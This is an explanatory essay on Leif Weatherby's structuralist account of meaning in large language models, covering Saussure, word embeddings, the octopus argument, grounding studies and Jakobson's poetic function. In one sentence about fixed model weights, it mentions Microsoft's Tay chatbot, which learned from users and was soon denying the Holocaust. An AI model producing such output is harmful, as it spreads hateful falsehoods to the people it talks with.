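# Leif Weatherby's structuralist account of meaning in large language models

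## Saussure's structuralism and why Weatherby wants to return to it

Leif Weatherby (2025), in *Language Machines*, argues that words get their meaning first from their relations to other words, and only then from referring to things in the world. His main evidence is the large language model (LLM), the kind of program behind ChatGPT, which learns to write fluently from text without first perceiving what the text is about. He concludes that the structuralists, the linguists and critics who followed the Swiss linguist Ferdinand de Saussure (1857–1913), were largely right about what language is, and that scholars should return to their methods.

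Weatherby teaches German at New York University and runs its Digital Theory Lab, a group that studies computing with the tools of the humanities. He came to AI from German Romanticism, the subject of an earlier book, and said in an interview for Write On! Radio's *Leif Weatherby* (2025) that his interest in language models began in 2019. That year OpenAI gave its model GPT-2 a prompt about scientists finding unicorns in the Andes, and the model produced a complete science news story with quotations from invented scientists. The story mistakenly gave the unicorns four horns, but Weatherby was struck more by the model's ability to imitate a whole genre, when earlier programs had barely managed a paragraph.

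### Signs and values

Saussure's ideas reached print in the *Course in General Linguistics* (1916), which colleagues assembled after his death. In his account, a sign joins a signifier to a signified. The signifier is a form, such as the sound-image of *tree*. The signified is the concept that form calls up, not an actual tree. Saussure calls the bond arbitrary because nothing in the sound suits it to the concept. French speakers say *arbre* and German speakers say *Baum*. Speakers still can't change the bond as they please. As Daniel Bashir points out in *the third Yes*, an essay on Weatherby's book, nobody can decree that *arbor* now means "cat" and expect others to understand.

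The observation that names are arbitrary was already old when Saussure made it. His more interesting claim is that the concepts they name are not given in advance either. Forster (2022), in *Are Large Language Models Operationalizations of Saussurean Structure?*, quotes his example of French *mouton* and English *sheep*. The two words can have the same meaning, since both can refer to the same animal. But English has a separate word, *mutton*, for the meat, while *mouton* covers both the animal and its meat. So *mouton* and *sheep* differ in what Saussure calls value, which depends on what other words the language has for related things. He makes the same point with three French expressions for fear, *redouter*, *craindre* and *avoir peur*. If *redouter* dropped out of French, the competing expressions would each take on part of its content.

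Saussure compares this with money. A coin buys bread, which is nothing like a coin, and it also has a definite relation to other coins. Likewise, a word can be exchanged for an idea and compared with other words. Bashir explains that, on Weatherby's reading, the exchange works only because the comparisons are already in place. Each concept is set apart by its contrast with the rest and is, in the translation Forster uses, "whatever the others are not".

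Saussure called the whole shared system of contrasts *langue* and a particular act of speaking or writing *parole*. He studied langue as it stands at a given moment and set its history aside, and critics have objected to this ever since.

### What the models do

An LLM handles text as tokens, each a word or part of a word. It represents each token by an embedding, a list of numbers that can be read as a position in a space of hundreds or thousands of dimensions. To train the model, engineers feed it real text and have it estimate the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. They then adjust its internal numbers, called weights, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next, and repeat this throughout the training text. According to the figure Weatherby gave Write On! Radio, the leading models of 2025 were trained on six to ten trillion tokens. To generate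 text, the program picks a probable next token, adds it to the passage and repeats the process. Although nobody supplies definitions, tokens that occur in similar surroundings end up with similar embeddings, so *dog* should be nearer to *poodle* than to *Constitution*.

The resemblance to Saussure is that no embedding is informative on its own. Peter Wolfendale, a philosopher who reviewed the book in *Computation and its Connotations*, points out that two networks which start from different random weights and train on the same text tend to arrive at roughly the same relative positions, and that these relations encode meaning. In the standard demonstration, subtracting the embedding of *man* from that of *king* and adding that of *woman* gives a result close to *queen*. This example is somewhat hand-picked. When Forster tried *bulldog* minus *dog* plus *cat* on an older set of word embeddings,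 he got *cat*, followed by nonsense such as "myoot" and "bohld".

Others noticed the likeness before Weatherby. Forster made the connection in July 2022, four months before ChatGPT appeared, though he was unsure how useful it would be. The best-known early statement is by Ted Underwood, a professor of information sciences and English at the University of Illinois. In *The Empirical Triumph of Theory* (2023), he imagined a graduate student who fell asleep in 1982, woke in 2022 and took LLMs to vindicate cultural theory. Every prompt is an act of parole put to something like a langue, and no conscious speaker organizes the reply.

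But Underwood also saw that if the author were dead, as the critic Roland Barthes announced, training models to predict the next word should have been enough. In practice, models perform better once engineers have also taught them to tell their own words from the user's, which brings back something like an author. This training is part of what turned GPT-3 into ChatGPT. Weatherby's book goes further than these precedents by setting structuralism against its rivals and trying to explain why the scholars best placed to claim a victory did not want it.

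### Syntax, statistics and structure

Weatherby discusses the rival views in the book's first chapter, which REINCANTAMENTO's *Drop #51. Poetics is All You Need* summarizes at length. He calls the linguist Noam Chomsky's position the syntax view. Chomsky holds that language is an inborn capacity of the human brain that builds an unlimited number of sentences by recursion, placing phrases inside phrases. He thinks linguists should explain why sentences have this layered structure and why speakers accept some strings of words and reject others, which no survey of written text can do, however large. On this view, an LLM is a pattern-matching engine whose output only looks like language.

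Most engineers who build language software work from the statistics view. Its motto comes from the British linguist J. R. Firth: "You shall know a word by the company it keeps!" On this view, meaning can be worked out from patterns of use, given enough text, and a theory of grammar is mostly a hindrance. Firth is an odd source for this view, though. Forster went back to his essay and found hardly anything about counting words. Firth's example was *ass*, which habitually keeps company with *you silly*, and he was more interested in the situation in which people speak.

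Saussure's view and the statistical one both locate meaning in relations among words. The engineer builds up from a word's neighbours in a body of text, whereas Saussure holds that the system as a whole comes first and gives each word its place. Weatherby calls this claim the differential hypothesis. Forster thinks that even the early word embeddings fit Saussure better than Firth. A program may process only a few neighbouring words at a time, but the space in which it places a word depends on the entire vocabulary.

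Weatherby also gives each view a philosophical ancestor. Robin Manley, who interviewed him for the *Journal of the History of Ideas* blog in June 2025, set out the scheme. Chomsky is a Kantian because he looks for the conditions that make language possible. The statisticians follow Hume and observe which words regularly go together. Structuralism is dialectical, meaning that it treats a system as a whole that can be seen through tensions among its parts. Weatherby told Manley that Saussure's two-sided sign is a variant of Marx's commodity, which has a use and a price. He thinks Chomsky's approach ends in the absurd position that words aren't language, and that the statistical approach gives "optimization without enlightenment".

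Weatherby relies on these labels more than they justify. Wolfendale, who had waited ten years for somebody to write this book, calls Chomsky a Cartesian and finds that the hints of Hegelian dialectics never amount to much. A reader's comment under Henry Farrell's review, *Cultural theory was right about the death of the author* (2025), makes a more basic objection. It argues that an LLM *is* a generative grammar in Chomsky's technical sense, though one of the weakest class, and that mathematicians already knew weak grammars can approximate stronger ones. Chomsky also studied syntax in isolation from meaning, so structuralists are not alone in treating language as a formal object.

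LLMs are evidence against the idea that fluent language requires an inborn human grammar, but they do not show that humans lack one. Weatherby told Manley that the models almost certainly work differently from people, who seem to need relatively little data. Chomsky set out to explain how children learn language from so little.

### How the humanities "lost language"

Weatherby's account of why literary scholars did not seize on large language models begins with Chomsky's followers driving structuralism out of linguistics. Structuralism survived in departments of literature and anthropology, where scholars applied it to myth, kinship and culture at large. In Wolfendale's summary, this move weakened the habit of treating language as a concrete object of study.

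Weatherby's more provocative charge is that the humanities themselves completed the turn away from Saussure's structuralism, under the influence of the French philosopher Jacques Derrida. In *Of Grammatology* (1967), Derrida focused on Saussure's remark that, historically, speech comes first. He took it as a symptom of an old philosophical prejudice that speech conveys a speaker's meaning directly and completely, while writing merely records it. Weatherby thinks Saussure was making the much more ordinary point that the values of signs shift and settle as people use them. Bashir, who defends Derrida elsewhere, agrees that there is good reason to resist drawing a verdict on Western metaphysics from this remark.

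Weatherby borrows two terms from the French writer Georges Bataille to describe what went wrong. A restricted economy is a closed system in which one can track what comes in and what goes out. A general economy includes everything that this accounting misses, such as waste and surplus. Derrida held that any bounded system of signs belongs to a general economy that exceeds it, and Weatherby does not really dispute this. He even grants that language has no master sign that could fix the value of all the others.

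Weatherby complains that critics learned to use "writing" and "trace" as names for a universal condition, stopped analysing particular sign systems, and left units and distributions to cognitive and data scientists. As a result, few people in the humanities have the tools to analyse an LLM, which is a restricted economy with a finite vocabulary and a finite set of weights. In a passage quoted in Farrell's review, he therefore calls for a return to "the broad-spectrum, concrete analysis of language that European structuralism advocated".

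This history is tidy, but Weatherby told Manley that he wrote the chapter as a polemic and that none of the book's histories is meant to be comprehensive. Bashir tests the history on Derrida, where it should be strongest, and uses two essays about James Joyce that do not fit it.

In "Two Words for Joyce", Derrida discusses the phrase "HE WAR" from *Finnegans Wake*. Read as English, it suggests that he makes war. In German, *war* means "was" and resembles *wahr*, "true". To count the words or languages in the phrase, a reader has to decide whether to read by ear or by eye and where one language stops. Bashir observes that this is also a question of how many tokens there are and which ones. Derrida seems to be doing the close accounting of units that he supposedly taught people to neglect. In "Ulysses Gramophone", he distinguishes two computers. One runs preset operations on Joyce's text. The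 other, which does not exist yet, would respond to the text with its own writing and take responsibility for that response.

Weatherby replied in a comment under the essay and mostly conceded the point about Derrida, whose work on writing and machines he called about as good as theory has so far managed. But he would not call "Ulysses Gramophone" a counter-tradition, and he still held Derrida partly responsible for what the next generation abandoned. He also noted that his reading of Saussure came from the scholar Sarah Pourciau.

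That reply changes what evidence the history needs. If Derrida did analyse particular systems, the fault lies with his readers, and a close reading of *Of Grammatology* cannot establish what thousands of critics did afterwards. One would have to look at syllabuses, journals and hiring. Weatherby offers his own training in literary theory, which left out the structuralists' links with Marx and with early language modelling. This is relevant, but it is only one person's experience. Farrell, who watched the prestige of theory collapse from a neighbouring field, says he has never read a convincing account of how it happened.

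Some theorists of LLMs see no need to return to the structuralism that preceded Derrida. Vromen (2024), in *Language Models as Semiotic Machines*, uses Saussure to explain word embeddings and then turns to Derrida for the rest. Models learn from writing alone, so for them writing cannot be a copy of speech. Vromen also quotes a passage of *Of Grammatology* in which Derrida brings cybernetics, the mid-century science of control and communication, into the field of writing. Carrigan (2026), in *The language that speaks itself*, expects LLMs to revive poststructuralism, the movement that Weatherby blames. The claim that poststructuralism was a wrong turn is therefore too weak to justify a return to structuralism, and the case for returning has to rest on how well structuralism describes the models.

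### Time, use and fixed weights

People also left structuralism behind because it couldn't account for change. Saussure set history aside to get a stable object of study, and poststructuralists gave up that stability to let change back in. *AIs Need Time To Work*, a reply to Bashir, applies this objection to language models. A model can adapt within a conversation and produce a passable Elizabethan sonnet, but its weights stay fixed whatever people type, so parole never changes langue. The reply calls it a category error to treat this limitation of the engineering as a discovery about language.

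Weatherby accepts the description, and told Manley that a user is always querying a cross-section of a recent state of written language, which companies update behind the scenes. He traces the practice to safety worries, particularly over Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its users and was denying the Holocaust within hours of its release. But he thinks the cross-section matches Saussure's account of language rather well. Saussure regarded present meanings as a sediment left by earlier use, and held that we learn more about what words mean from the present system than from their history. A model trained on much of the written record contains a great deal of this sediment, even if, as Weatherby suspects, its output leans heavily towards the present.

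This answers half of the objection. Sediment explains how a model that never changes can still write in the manner of 1600, but not how *mutton* and *sheep* came to mean different things. By Weatherby's own reading of the disputed remark about speech, Saussure thought that values settle through use. Bashir also finds the analogy weak here, because langue is a social fact that speakers keep adjusting, while a model's version of it is a statistical product that engineers fit to data and then correct.

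The other half is easy to overstate, though. A model's weights stay fixed during a chat, but a single conversation between two people does not change English either. Changes accumulate when many speakers pick up one another's habits. The difference is that speakers change their language simply by continuing to talk, whereas a chatbot's users change the model only if its makers collect new text and train on it, a process that, Weatherby told Manley, the companies often keep secret.

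## Meaning as difference, and the argument against putting reference first

Weatherby's case for Saussure depends on a distinction between two hypotheses that are easy to confuse. The statistics view rests on the distributional hypothesis, which holds that one can infer what a word means from the words that occur around it. This is a claim about evidence, and it leaves open what meaning is. *Umbrella* may occur near *rain* simply because people put up umbrellas when it rains, in which case text is a record of the world and a patient reader can infer facts about the world from it.

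The differential hypothesis is about what meaning consists of. If the whole system of signs comes first, as Saussure held, the word *umbrella* has no meaning to infer until that system exists. Weatherby told Manley that the system then "precipitates" reference, along with the other local functions of language. So one can accept that the words that appear around a word are good evidence of its meaning and still deny that meaning consists of differences among words.

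### Three words in a plane

A toy example shows how far the mathematics supports Saussure. Suppose a model has only three words and gives each an embedding of two numbers. *Cat* is (1, 0), *dog* is (0.8, 0.6) and *tax* is (0, 1). Two words can be compared by their dot product, which is the product of their first numbers plus the product of their second numbers. For *cat* and *dog* it is 1 × 0.8 + 0 × 0.6 = 0.8. For *dog* and *tax* it is 0.6, and for *cat* and *tax* it is 0. Drawn as arrows from (0, 0), all three embeddings have length 1, so the dot product depends only on the angle between them, and a higher number means a closer pair.

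Rotating all the embeddings by 90 degrees anticlockwise moves *cat* to (0, 1), *dog* to (−0.6, 0.8) and *tax* to (−1, 0). Every coordinate has changed, and *cat* is now where *tax* was, but the dot products are still 0.8, 0.6 and 0. A real model would produce the same text after such a rotation if engineers adjusted its other weights to match. The pair (0, 1) therefore has nothing to do with cats or taxes in itself, and only an embedding's position relative to the others matters, much as Saussure said of value.

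This doesn't show that relative position is meaning. The same three dot products would also fit *tea*, *coffee* and *import*. A larger vocabulary would rule out many such substitutions, but we still couldn't tell from the numbers why *cat* and *dog* are close. Perhaps the grouping is just a convention of English, or perhaps cats and dogs are alike and people write about them in similar ways.

The example also falls short of Saussure's stronger claim, that each sign depends on all the others. Deleting *tax* leaves the dot product of *cat* and *dog* at 0.8, whereas Saussure expected a lost word's neighbours to take over its content. Training comes closer to his system, because the probabilities a model assigns to all possible next tokens must add up to one, so raising one token's probability lowers the others'.

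### Does successful prediction favour Saussure?

Wolfendale, in *Computation and its Connotations*, thinks the agreement between separately trained networks validates the differential hypothesis. But those networks were trained on the same text, and anyone who holds the distributional hypothesis would expect them to agree too.

In his interview with Manley, Weatherby argues that the way LLMs are built already suggests structuralism, because engineers compress a huge amount of text into a matrix and a user then samples from it. That is a fair description of a finished model, in which the whole system exists before any reply. Training reverses this order, because the system takes shape through predictions about particular tokens in particular passages.

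It is hard to think of an experiment that would separate the two hypotheses. Suppose researchers replaced *redouter* with *craindre* throughout a body of French text and trained a new model on it. Saussure would expect *craindre* to take on some of the lost word's value. A distributionalist would expect the same, because *craindre* now appears everywhere *redouter* used to. The success of LLMs therefore supports the idea the hypotheses share, that relations among words carry enough information to produce fluent writing, but it doesn't favour Saussure's version. The case for his version has to rest on how well it explains language rather than on what it predicts.

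### The ladder of reference

Both hypotheses conflict with a view Weatherby calls the ladder of reference. On this view, language rests on words that pick out things, and everything else it does, including syntax, rhetoric, poetry and ideology, is a higher rung. In a passage Farrell quotes in *Cultural theory was right about the death of the author*, Weatherby says that LLMs should lead us to abandon this "primacy of reference". He is denying that contact with the world is what makes words meaningful, but, as Farrell points out, he isn't denying that the world exists.

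Weatherby blames the ladder mostly on logical positivism, a movement of philosophers in interwar Vienna who wanted a purified language for science. According to REINCANTAMENTO, Rudolf Carnap brought the movement's ideas to the University of Chicago in the mid-1930s, along with the German logician Gottlob Frege's distinction between *Sinn* (sense) and *Bedeutung*, which translators usually render as "reference". Weatherby observes that *Bedeutung* literally means "meaning" in German, and he takes it to be Frege's notion of meaning.

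Wolfendale objects that this reverses Frege's view. Frege wanted to explain why "the morning star is the evening star" is informative. Both phrases refer to Venus, so if meaning were reference, the sentence would mean only that Venus is Venus. Frege answered that the phrases differ in sense, and that one can understand either without the other. He also held that a whole sentence refers to one of two things, the true or the false, so if meaning were reference, all true sentences would mean the same thing.

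Wolfendale is right about this, and the mistake leads Weatherby to overlook Frege as a possible ally. Saussure's point about *mouton* and *sheep* is rather like Frege's, since in both cases two expressions pick out the same thing but contribute differently to language. The resemblance ends there, because a Fregean sense is a way of picking something out, while a Saussurean value is a word's place among other words.

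Still, the ladder describes many of Frege's successors better than it describes Frege. He also thought that the sense of a sentence lies in its truth conditions, that is, in how things would have to be for it to be true. Wolfendale accepts that this led most analytic philosophers to explain meaning through the world, and he thinks Weatherby is justified in criticizing them. They could have avoided the ladder by starting, as Wolfendale would, from whole sentences and explaining them by what can be inferred from them.

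### The argument in steps

As his reviewers present it, Weatherby argues from the first two of the following claims to the last. The argument also needs the third, which is easy to overlook:

1. A model trained only on text has no direct contact with the things its words are about.
2. Such a model produces meaningful language.
3. If words had to refer before they could mean anything, a system with no direct contact with things could not produce meaningful language.
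4. So meaning does not require reference first.

Bender and Koller deny (2), that the model's language is meaningful. Mandelkern and Linzen give a reason to doubt (3), since they think that words can refer to things their user has had no direct contact with. Training on images makes (1) false of many current models, though not of those trained on text alone. Wolfendale's complaint does not challenge any of these steps, but questions who ever held the view that (4) rejects.

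Weatherby's evidence for (2) is that nobody can reliably tell a model's writing from a person's. He told Manley that his university switched off its plagiarism software almost as soon as ChatGPT came out. He said this failure to distinguish the two shows that engineers have "basically captured language along its most essential axis". His critics can agree that the two are indistinguishable but reply that the model's writing has the form of language without the meaning.

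### The octopus

Two computational linguists, Bender and Koller (2020), give the best-known version of that reply in *Climbing towards NLU*. They use "form" for the observable side of language, such as marks on a page, bytes in a file and movements of the mouth. They use "meaning" for the relation between form and something outside language, in particular what a speaker intends to communicate. Because a language model is trained only on form, they conclude that it cannot learn meaning, however much data it is given.

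Bender and Koller illustrate this with two English speakers, A and B, stranded on separate islands and sending each other messages through an underwater cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it becomes good at predicting B's replies, and one day it cuts the cable and answers in B's place. Small talk goes well. When A sends instructions for a coconut catapult, the octopus gets by with "Cool idea, great job!", because B used to say that in response to similar messages. Then a bear attacks A, who asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, and the octopus can't give useful advice. When Bender and Koller gave GPT-2 the same request for help, it generated "You're not going to get away with this!"

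Part of this argument follows almost directly from defining meaning as a relation to something outside language, since relations inside language then cannot amount to meaning. Weatherby rejects that definition. The two sides still agree on more than one would expect, because Bender and Koller accept that neural networks capture similarity of meaning between words, though they call it only "a weak reflection of actual meaning".

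The rest is a prediction that a system trained on form alone will eventually make mistakes that reveal its lack of understanding. The examples have dated badly. Today's chatbots give sensible advice about bears and can often work out what a short Java program will print, another task that Bender and Koller thought no model could learn from code alone. This doesn't refute them, though. They allowed that captioned photographs could supply some grounding, and that unit tests could too, if the developer equipped the learner to interpret them. Unit tests state what a program should return for a given input. Companies now train models on images, code with tests and people's judgements of the answers, so hardly any commercial model is still in the octopus's position.

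### Inherited reference

Bender and Koller compare the model's situation to learning Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese, an example from the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad. According to *Machines of Meaning* (Nunes and Antunes, 2024), Harnad concluded that the meaning of such symbols is "parasitic" on what they mean to us. He intended this as a criticism, but one can ask why this dependence would be a fault.

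In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) argue that people depend on one another's words in much the same way. They imagine Luke, a student who has read just one sentence about the mathematician Peano, which wrongly credits him with Gödel's proof that arithmetic is incomplete. When Luke repeats the sentence, he says something false about Peano, so his word refers to Peano, even though the only substantial thing he believes about Peano is true of Gödel. Ants that happened to trace the same sentence in the sand would say nothing about anyone, because they don't belong, as Luke does, to a community whose use of the name goes back to Peano.

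This is externalism, the view that what a word refers to depends on the word's history and not only on what its user knows. It applies to ordinary nouns too. Many English speakers can't tell an elm from a beech, but a speaker who points at an elm and says "this is a beech" has still said something false, because the word refers to whatever experts apply it to. The words in a language model's training text have the same kind of history, so the model's words may refer to things it has no access to.

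Mandelkern and Linzen don't claim to have settled whether a model's words refer. They think this depends on whether the model belongs to our linguistic community, which may require at least an implicit intention to use words as others do. They treat whether the model itself refers to anything as a separate question. Even so, their argument weakens Weatherby's. If a model's words get their reference from past human use, the model shows that a newcomer can join a language without connecting it to the world again, but not that meaning can exist before reference.

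REINCANTAMENTO raises this objection and answers on Weatherby's behalf that a more basic process generates meaning, which Weatherby identifies with the poetic function of language. That may explain how a model puts sentences together, but the words in them still have a human history.

Externalism also creates a difficulty for the differential hypothesis. Mandelkern and Linzen use a thought experiment by the philosopher Hilary Putnam, who imagined a Twin Earth where the liquid in the rivers looks and behaves like water but has a different chemical composition. Before anyone on either planet knows chemistry, the two populations could write the same texts. Models trained on those texts could have the same weights, and *water* would still refer to different liquids. A system of differences therefore doesn't fix reference by itself, just as the dot products above don't fix which three words they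 belong to. Saussure could reply that value was never supposed to be reference. But Weatherby says that reference precipitates from the system, so he needs to add something about the world that determines what words refer to.

### Testing what text leaves out

In *Symbols and grounding in large language models*, Pavlick (2023) treats comparing grounded and ungrounded representations as a way to test whether grounding makes a measurable difference. If the representations turn out alike, there is little reason to say that grounding matters, and the philosophical dispute would matter less.

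Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, compared models with people on about 4,400 English words. The human ratings came from two existing collections, with 829 and 3,500 participants. They covered seven general dimensions, such as how pleasant, exciting or easy to imagine a thing is, plus six senses and five parts of the body. A participant might rate how much one experiences *flower* by smelling, or through actions of the torso.

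The researchers gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM 2 and Gemini 1.0 Pro nearly the same instructions. They changed one question to ask how far "human beings" experience each thing, because a model kept replying that it had no body. They then checked whether a model's ratings matched an individual person's less closely than another person's ratings did. The table shows the number of comparisons in which they found no such shortfall.

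| Kind of dimension | Comparisons | No shortfall found | Of these, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 28 | 16 | 7 |
| Sensory | 24 | 4 | 4 |
| Motor | 20 | 2 | 2 |

Text seems to convey how pleasant a flower is much better than it conveys what people do with one. GPT-4 was also trained on images, and its advantage over GPT-3.5 was largest on dimensions that people associate with vision. This is weak evidence that the images were responsible, because the two models differ in other ways that OpenAI has not disclosed. Gemini was trained on images too, but had no successes on sensory or motor dimensions. Xu and colleagues report that DeepSeek-V3, a later model trained on text, did about as well as GPT-4.

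These models are old, since the researchers collected the GPT ratings in May and June 2023, and two studies from 2026 point to a different conclusion. Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, began with GPT-4o-mini, a small model that accepts images. Its ratings agreed poorly with people's, with a correlation of −0.08 for vision, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. After further training on human ratings of other words, the correlation rose above 0.8 on seven of the eleven sensory and motor dimensions. Training on Dutch ratings also improved the model's English ones.

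So a model can learn a good deal about bodily experience from symbols, if someone has written down the right ones. This supports Weatherby against anyone who thinks such knowledge can only come from a body. But the numbers came from people with bodies, so this is also a small example of a model inheriting a connection to the world from them.

*The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) tested 21 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models rated nouns on 14 dimensions, and larger models' ratings were closer to people's. The best model reached an average correlation of 0.76 with people, against an estimated ceiling of 0.89 for agreement between groups of people.

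The results were very different when the researchers gave the models 293 abstract nouns, such as *justice*, and asked for four properties or situations that came to mind. They sorted the answers into sensory and motor, emotional, social and purely verbal associations, and compared the mix for each word with the human one. No model scored above 0.37, while the human ceiling was about 0.97, and larger models did not reliably score higher. The models' answers included more verbal associations and fewer emotional ones than people's answers did. They were also much more similar to one another than to people's answers.

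Models can report that a word has to do with emotion when someone asks, but they don't bring it up as people do, so missing information doesn't fully explain the gap. The models' reliance on other words is decent evidence for a structuralist description of LLMs, since we would expect it of a system that works by relations among signs. But the contrast with people makes it harder to extend that description to them. Saussure's signified is a concept, and if human concepts are partly made of feelings and bodily habits, differences among words don't fully account for them.

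### What do the models converge on?

The similarity of models to one another has also encouraged an almost opposite conclusion. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that neural networks trained on different kinds of data, such as text and images, converge on a shared representation of reality as they grow. *Modulating Cross-Modal Convergence with Single-Stimulus, Intra-Modal Dispersion* (2026) attributes to them one explanation, that the networks pick up the same regularities of the environment. If so, a language model's system of differences would be tracking the world.

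Bashir reads the convergence the other way in *the third Yes*. He thinks models converge on a system of values that happens to be useful for getting around in the world. This is plausible for two language models, since they are trained on much the same writing, but less so when one of the networks has been trained only on pictures and has no signs to share. Even then, people chose what to photograph, often for reasons that their language makes salient.

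The evidence for convergence now looks weaker. Huh and colleagues used 1,024 images with captions. For each image, they found its nearest neighbours in a vision model and checked how many of those neighbours' captions were also near the image's own caption in a language model. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, found that this measure captures only coarse structure. With more images and captions, the agreement collapses unless the number of neighbours counted grows in proportion. The earlier trend of stronger language models aligning better with vision models also levels off for recent language models.

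Coarse agreement casts doubt on the idea that language models have learned only the conventions of a sign system, but it doesn't show that they are all approaching one picture of reality. It is even compatible with a modest Saussurean view, in which the world explains why sheep end up closer to goats than to taxes, but separating sheep from mutton takes a particular language. However, the finer details could also disagree simply because captions leave out most of what is in a picture.

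## Jakobson's poetic function and the attention mechanism

If reference doesn't come first, Weatherby needs another source of meaning. He finds it in the work of Roman Jakobson (1896–1982), a Russian-born linguist who helped bring structuralism from Prague to the United States. In *Linguistics and Poetics*, a conference paper published in 1960, Jakobson asked what makes a verbal message a work of art. He began by listing everything a message can do.

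### Six functions and two axes

According to Jakobson, communication involves a speaker, a listener, a message, something the message is about, a shared code, and a channel between speaker and listener. Each of these six elements gives language a function.

| Function | What the message focuses on | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Referential | What it is about | "The train leaves at nine" |
| Emotive | The speaker | "Tut! Tut!" |
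| Conative | The listener | "Drink!" |
| Phatic | The channel | "Hello, do you hear me?" |
| Metalingual | The code | "A sophomore is a second-year student" |
| Poetic | The message itself | "Horrible Harry" |

Almost all messages have more than one function, and they differ mainly in which one dominates. In one of Jakobson's examples, a girl always spoke of "the horrible Harry". When someone asked why he wasn't dreadful or disgusting instead, she could only say that *horrible* fitted him better. She was choosing the word for its sound without realizing it.

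Jakobson distinguishes selection from combination. A speaker who wants to say that a child is asleep selects a noun from a set such as *child*, *kid*, *youngster* and *tot*, and a verb from *sleeps*, *dozes*, *nods* and *naps*, then combines them. The words within each set are equivalent in some respect, whereas the words in the sentence are just next to each other. In Jakobson's formula, the poetic function projects equivalence from the axis of selection onto the axis of combination, so that neighbouring words are also equivalent in some respect. For example, a speaker might choose *the tot nods* because *tot* and *nods* share a vowel.

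Jakobson's best-known example of the poetic function is "I like Ike", the slogan of Dwight Eisenhower's 1952 presidential campaign. It has three syllables, all with the same diphthong. *Like* rhymes with *Ike* and contains it, which Jakobson takes as an image of a feeling that envelops its object. *Ike* in turn contains *I*, which he takes as an image of the beloved enveloping the lover. Few voters probably noticed all this, but "I support Dwight" would have been a much less effective slogan. Jakobson still calls the poetic function secondary here, since the slogan's main purpose was to win votes.

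Metalanguage, such as the definition "Mare is the female of the horse", also puts equivalent expressions in a row, but Jakobson considers it the opposite of poetry. A definition uses a sequence of words to state an equation, while "in poetry the equation is used to build a sequence". According to REINCANTAMENTO, Weatherby emphasizes this contrast because he is looking for a process that generates language rather than one that explains it.

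### How attention works

Embeddings provide something like the axis of selection, since words that could replace one another tend to have similar embeddings. But older systems that had only word embeddings couldn't combine words into sensible sentences. The transformer, the design behind today's LLMs, does this with the help of attention.

For every token in a passage, the model computes three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. It obtains them by multiplying its current representation of the token by three matrices that it learned in training. To update one token, it takes the dot product of that token's query with the key of each token it can draw on. The higher the result, the more that token's value contributes to the update. The whole calculation is

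softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V

Q, K and V contain the queries, keys and values, with one row per token. QKᵀ is the table of dot products between queries and keys, and d is the number of entries in a key. Dividing by √d stops the scores from growing just because the keys are long. Softmax then raises *e* to the power of each score and divides by the token's total, which turns the token's scores into positive weights that add up to one.

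Suppose the passage is "Anna says she", and the scaled scores for updating *she* are 2 for *Anna*, 1 for *says* and 0 for *she* itself. Raising *e* to these powers gives about 7.39, 2.72 and 1. Dividing each by their sum, 11.11, gives weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the values are (1, 0) for *Anna*, (0, 1) for *says* and (1, 1) for *she*, the weighted sum is about (0.76, 0.33). The model multiplies this result by one more matrix and adds it to its representation of *she*, which now contains information about Anna.

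A model that writes text applies this only to the current token and earlier ones. Each layer has many attention heads, which do the calculation in parallel with different matrices. Attention moves information between positions, and multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layers then process each position separately.

### The poetic heat map

Weatherby claims that a model learns "how the message relates to itself" by passing text through attention. Since Jakobson defined the poetic function as a focus on the message for its own sake, Weatherby concludes that attention realizes it. He says that an LLM "grounds all other functions in the poetic", and that reference and the other functions arise from it. In *Computation and its Connotations*, Wolfendale explains the idea by comparing the model to a poet who connects words through rhythm and rhyme without regard for the consequences. In the same way, a model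 produces a coherent reply whether or not the reply is correct. Wolfendale thinks this is why LLMs are better at imitating an overall tone than at reporting individual facts.

The book's central image for this is the "poetic heat map". In a passage that REINCANTAMENTO quotes, Weatherby uses the term for the model's value matrix and says the next word comes from a pool of words that "show up hot, like on a weather map".

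This treats three different quantities as one. The value matrix contains what each token can contribute, which in the example above is (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). It doesn't show which token is hot. Researchers often draw attention weights, such as the 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 above, as a heat map, but these weights apply only to tokens already in the passage. The next word might be *won*, which has no attention weight because it isn't there yet. The model calculates its probability separately, after the last layer, by scoring every token in its vocabulary and applying another softmax. Programs often then choose from only the few most likely tokens, which are the closest match to Weatherby's pool of hot words.

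The heat map still works as a loose name for the whole process that turns a passage into next-word probabilities. Weatherby may intend this, since he also describes the heat map as a compression of the vocabulary "as valued by the attention heads". But if the heat map stands for the whole model, the specific link between attention and the poetic function weakens, because the MLP layers do much of the computation.

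### Is attention poetic?

A larger problem is that a message can relate to itself without being poetic. To continue "Anna says she" sensibly, a model has to connect *she* with *Anna*. The connection lies inside the message, but it concerns whom the pronoun refers to. Jakobson's poetic function requires the parts of a message to be equivalent, as *like* and *Ike* are in sound. Attention doesn't require this, because queries and keys come from different matrices, so a high score can link two tokens that aren't alike in any way. The link also runs in one direction, from *she* back to *Anna*, while rhyme is mutual.

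Training gives attention no particular bias towards form either. A model learns whatever helps it predict the next token, including grammar, facts and logical relations. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku supplies the opposite of *small*. The model's representation of "opposite" seems to work partly by changing where attention heads attend. Supplying an opposite is a metalingual task, so attention also appears to serve the function that Jakobson contrasted most sharply with the poetic one.

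Jakobson also ranked the functions differently. He held that the poetic function dominates in verbal art and is a "subsidiary, accessory constituent" everywhere else. He agreed with the linguist Edward Sapir that, on the whole, "ideation reigns supreme in language". He considered poetics a part of linguistics, whereas Weatherby wants "poetics encompassing linguistics and much else". Weatherby can reverse Jakobson's ranking, but he then needs evidence from the models themselves, because he can't cite Jakobson in support.

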